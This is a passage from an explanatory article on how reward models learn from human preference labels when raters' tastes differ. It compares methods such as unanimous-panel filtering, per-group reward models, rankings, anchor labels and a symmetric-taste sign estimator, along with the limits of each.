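Unanimous panels can be very rare. Suppose the 60/40 population consists of five equally common types, three that favour A by 2 and two that favour B by 4. A panel with one member of each type unanimously picks A 0.022% of the time and B 0.163% of the time. The log-odds are −2, five times the true average of −0.4, as the formula predicts. But only about one panel in 540 is unanimous, so 5,000 labels would produce about two usable results.

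Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer trains the language model directly, any method that converges to the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores, and using the averages to relabel the data. This uses all the labels but requires training and storing several models.

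In a test with three simulated types of rater who liked long, short and medium-length answers, reward models trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of pairs, up from 89.6% for the standard fit. The researchers kept drawing simulated labels for each pair until the three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

Group labels can change the result in real data too. Shirali and colleagues analysed a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the researchers estimated utilities separately by political leaning, the most negative of the four answers had the highest average utility. The Borda count, which the standard fit follows, ranked the third answer first, although no group liked it best. But dividing people by politics only helps if those who share a leaning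 also share preferences, because otherwise the original problem recurs within each group.

Learning each individual's preferences avoids the need for groups but normally takes many choices per person. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reduce that number by assuming that everyone's tastes depend on the same few features of the items. One person's choices then give evidence about how those features matter, which helps estimate the preferences of people who judged different items. The method ranks items for each individual and for the whole population, with a measure of uncertainty for each ranking. It could miss a taste that depends on a feature few other people care about.

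Knowing who answered can also make things worse if a developer treats disagreement as error. *TRUST, DON'T TRUST, OR FLIP* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns one shared reward and a trust value for each annotator. It ignores annotators whose trust value is near zero and reverses the choices of those whose value is negative. This recovers useful information from people who deliberately give wrong answers, and it led to better behaviour on simulated control tasks. But if the groups in the 60/40 example disagreed in the same way on every pair, the method would give the minority negative trust and count their strong preference for B as support for A.

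### Ranking three or more outputs

A ranking links several choices to one person even if that person stays anonymous. Suppose half the users prefer A to B by 2 and B to C by 2, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared. If people build a ranking by picking a favourite and then choosing between the remaining two, with the same kind of randomness as in the Bradley–Terry model, the rankings look quite different:

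| Ranking | Two opposed camps | Nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| C > B > A | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| Each of the other four | 5.9% | 16.7% |

Some developers already collect this information but discard it. The InstructGPT contractors ranked whole sets of outputs, but the reward model learned from pairs drawn from those rankings. Splitting a ranking into pairs removes the evidence that the camps exist, unless the developer records which pairs came from the same ranking.

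Detecting two camps is easier than calculating their average utilities, which requires enough outputs and a model of how many types there are and how each type chooses. Shirali and colleagues warn that EM-DPO, a method for finding types automatically, is not guaranteed to succeed and can identify the types only under extra assumptions. In a simulation with several choices from each user, Aouad and colleagues found that sorting users into two types improved on the standard fit, but using three or five types gave worse results than using two.

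Rankings reveal how strongly people prefer one output to another only if each person's choices vary from one time to the next. In the earlier population that split 55%, 35% and 10% between three fixed rankings, complete rankings would show those shares exactly, but not how much the people who put B second value it. Ranking is also slower than comparing two outputs, because the person has to read every output and remember the differences.

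### Checking outputs against a fixed standard

To fix the scale of the averages and spreads in distributional preference learning, Fang and colleagues add two anchor labels, which record whether an output passes a low standard and whether it passes a high one. If scores follow a bell curve, two pass rates are enough to determine both unknowns. With standards t₁ and t₂, and with z₁ and z₂ as the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two pass rates,

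spread = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and average = t₁ + spread × z₁.

Suppose the standards are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". An output that 84% of people call acceptable and 50% call good has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2, so people disagree about it more.

The labels are simple to collect because a judge looks at one output at a time, but they require everyone to mean the same thing by "acceptable". A strict judge and a lenient one can give different labels to an output they value equally. Assuming a bell curve is also a problem when a minority has a lot at stake, because someone who finds an output mildly unpleasant and someone who finds it deeply offensive both mark it unacceptable. The formula calculates how bad the output is for them from the assumed shape of the curve, not from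 anything they reported.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with two standards set at fixed percentiles of scores from an existing reward model or an AI judge, rather than with people's own standards. When the scores came from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small reward model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the standard fit. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it did slightly worse than the standard fit (58.2% against 59.3%). The improvement on RewardBench could have come from the AI judge's knowledge of what a good answer looks like, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned people's average utility.

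### Assuming that tastes are symmetric

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs no extra data. It assumes that tastes are symmetric, so the output that wins most comparisons of a pair is also better on average. It fits scores to match as many recorded choices as possible, ignoring how far apart the scores are.

With three outputs, the sign estimator can correct a mistake in the standard fit. Suppose the average utilities are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. Everyone agrees about B and C, but half the users value A at 4.2 and half at −3.8. A beats B 50.4% of the time and C 57.0% of the time, while B beats C 88.1% of the time. If judges compare every pair equally often, the standard fit puts B first because it wins more comparisons overall. The sign estimator correctly puts A first. However, it would need about 54,000 comparisons to tell a 50.4% win rate from an even split with a 5%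 chance of error.

The impossibility result still holds, because it covers procedures that must work for every population. The symmetry assumption rules out the lopsided populations used in its proof, where a few people care enormously and many don't care at all. It also rules out the 60/40 example, where the average gap is −0.4, so the majority is 2.4 above the average and the minority is 3.6 below it. In that example, A wins 53.6% of comparisons, so the sign estimator would wrongly rank A first. The developer couldn't detect the error from the data, because a symmetric population in which A really is better could produce the same win rate.

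Symmetry is more plausible for some tasks than for others. Economists often assume bell-shaped tastes, which are symmetric, but that assumption fits poorly when an output seriously harms a few people. The estimator still beat the standard fit on Aouad and colleagues' digital twins, whose tastes weren't symmetric. However, those simulated users differed only mildly, with their chances of picking an output typically about 10 percentage points apart.

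Even when its assumption holds, the estimator recovers the order of the outputs but not the size of the gaps between them. Aouad and colleagues prove that its error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

Another assumption, which allows lopsided tastes, is that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between people. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Fox and colleagues that the average weights are then identified if the pairs vary continuously and include some that are almost identical. Everyone's utility gap on such pairs is small, so pooling barely distorts the result. In the 60/40 example, a developer could compare B with an output that differs from it in the same way as A but only a tenth as much. The pooled choices would then correctly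 favour B, but seeing this reliably takes over 7,000 comparisons. A smaller minority with stronger feelings would require even closer pairs and more data, so this result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem either.

### Caution, copying and shared errors

A method that corrects for differing tastes can still go wrong for other reasons. Some people are more cautious than others, which makes their choices more consistent than the strength of their preferences would suggest. Others may copy an earlier verdict they can see.

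| Method | If some people are more cautious | If judges copy visible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated comparisons | Gives cautious people too much weight | Copied answers look like firm preferences |
| Response times | Gives cautious people too little weight | Quick copying looks like strong preference |
| A reward model for each group | Gives cautious groups too much weight | Groups look more alike than they are |
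| Rankings of several outputs | Gives cautious people too much weight | Opposed camps may disappear |
| Anchor labels | Depends on whether standards are shared | Copied labels make people seem to agree |
| Sign estimator | Tastes may stop looking symmetric | Follows the early verdicts |

Developers can prevent copying by hiding earlier verdicts. They can reduce the effect of caution by, for example, timing each choice and collecting enough choices from each group to estimate that group's threshold.

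No method in the table can correct an error that all the judges share. In the earlier example with three lease summaries, all the judges are drawn to length and favour the longest summary, which is the worst. Asking them again gives the same win rates. If their attraction to length speeds up their decisions as a real preference would, response times also support the wrong order. Separate reward models for each group all learn to favour the longest summary, so their average favours it too. Full rankings put it first most often, and judges who are impressed by length will also be more likely to call it "good". The sign estimator ranks it first because it wins most of its comparisons.

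The trust values in Hosseini and colleagues' method come closest to addressing such errors, since they can reverse the choices of a judge who is consistently wrong. But reversing every score and every trust value together fits the choices equally well. To decide which version is right, the method assumes that reliable judges outnumber those who consistently choose the worse output. When most judges share the error, the method treats them as reliable and reverses the choices of the few who noticed what the long summary left out. Correcting the order requires evidence from outside the pool, such as pairs with known answers or judges who have checked the summaries against the lease.
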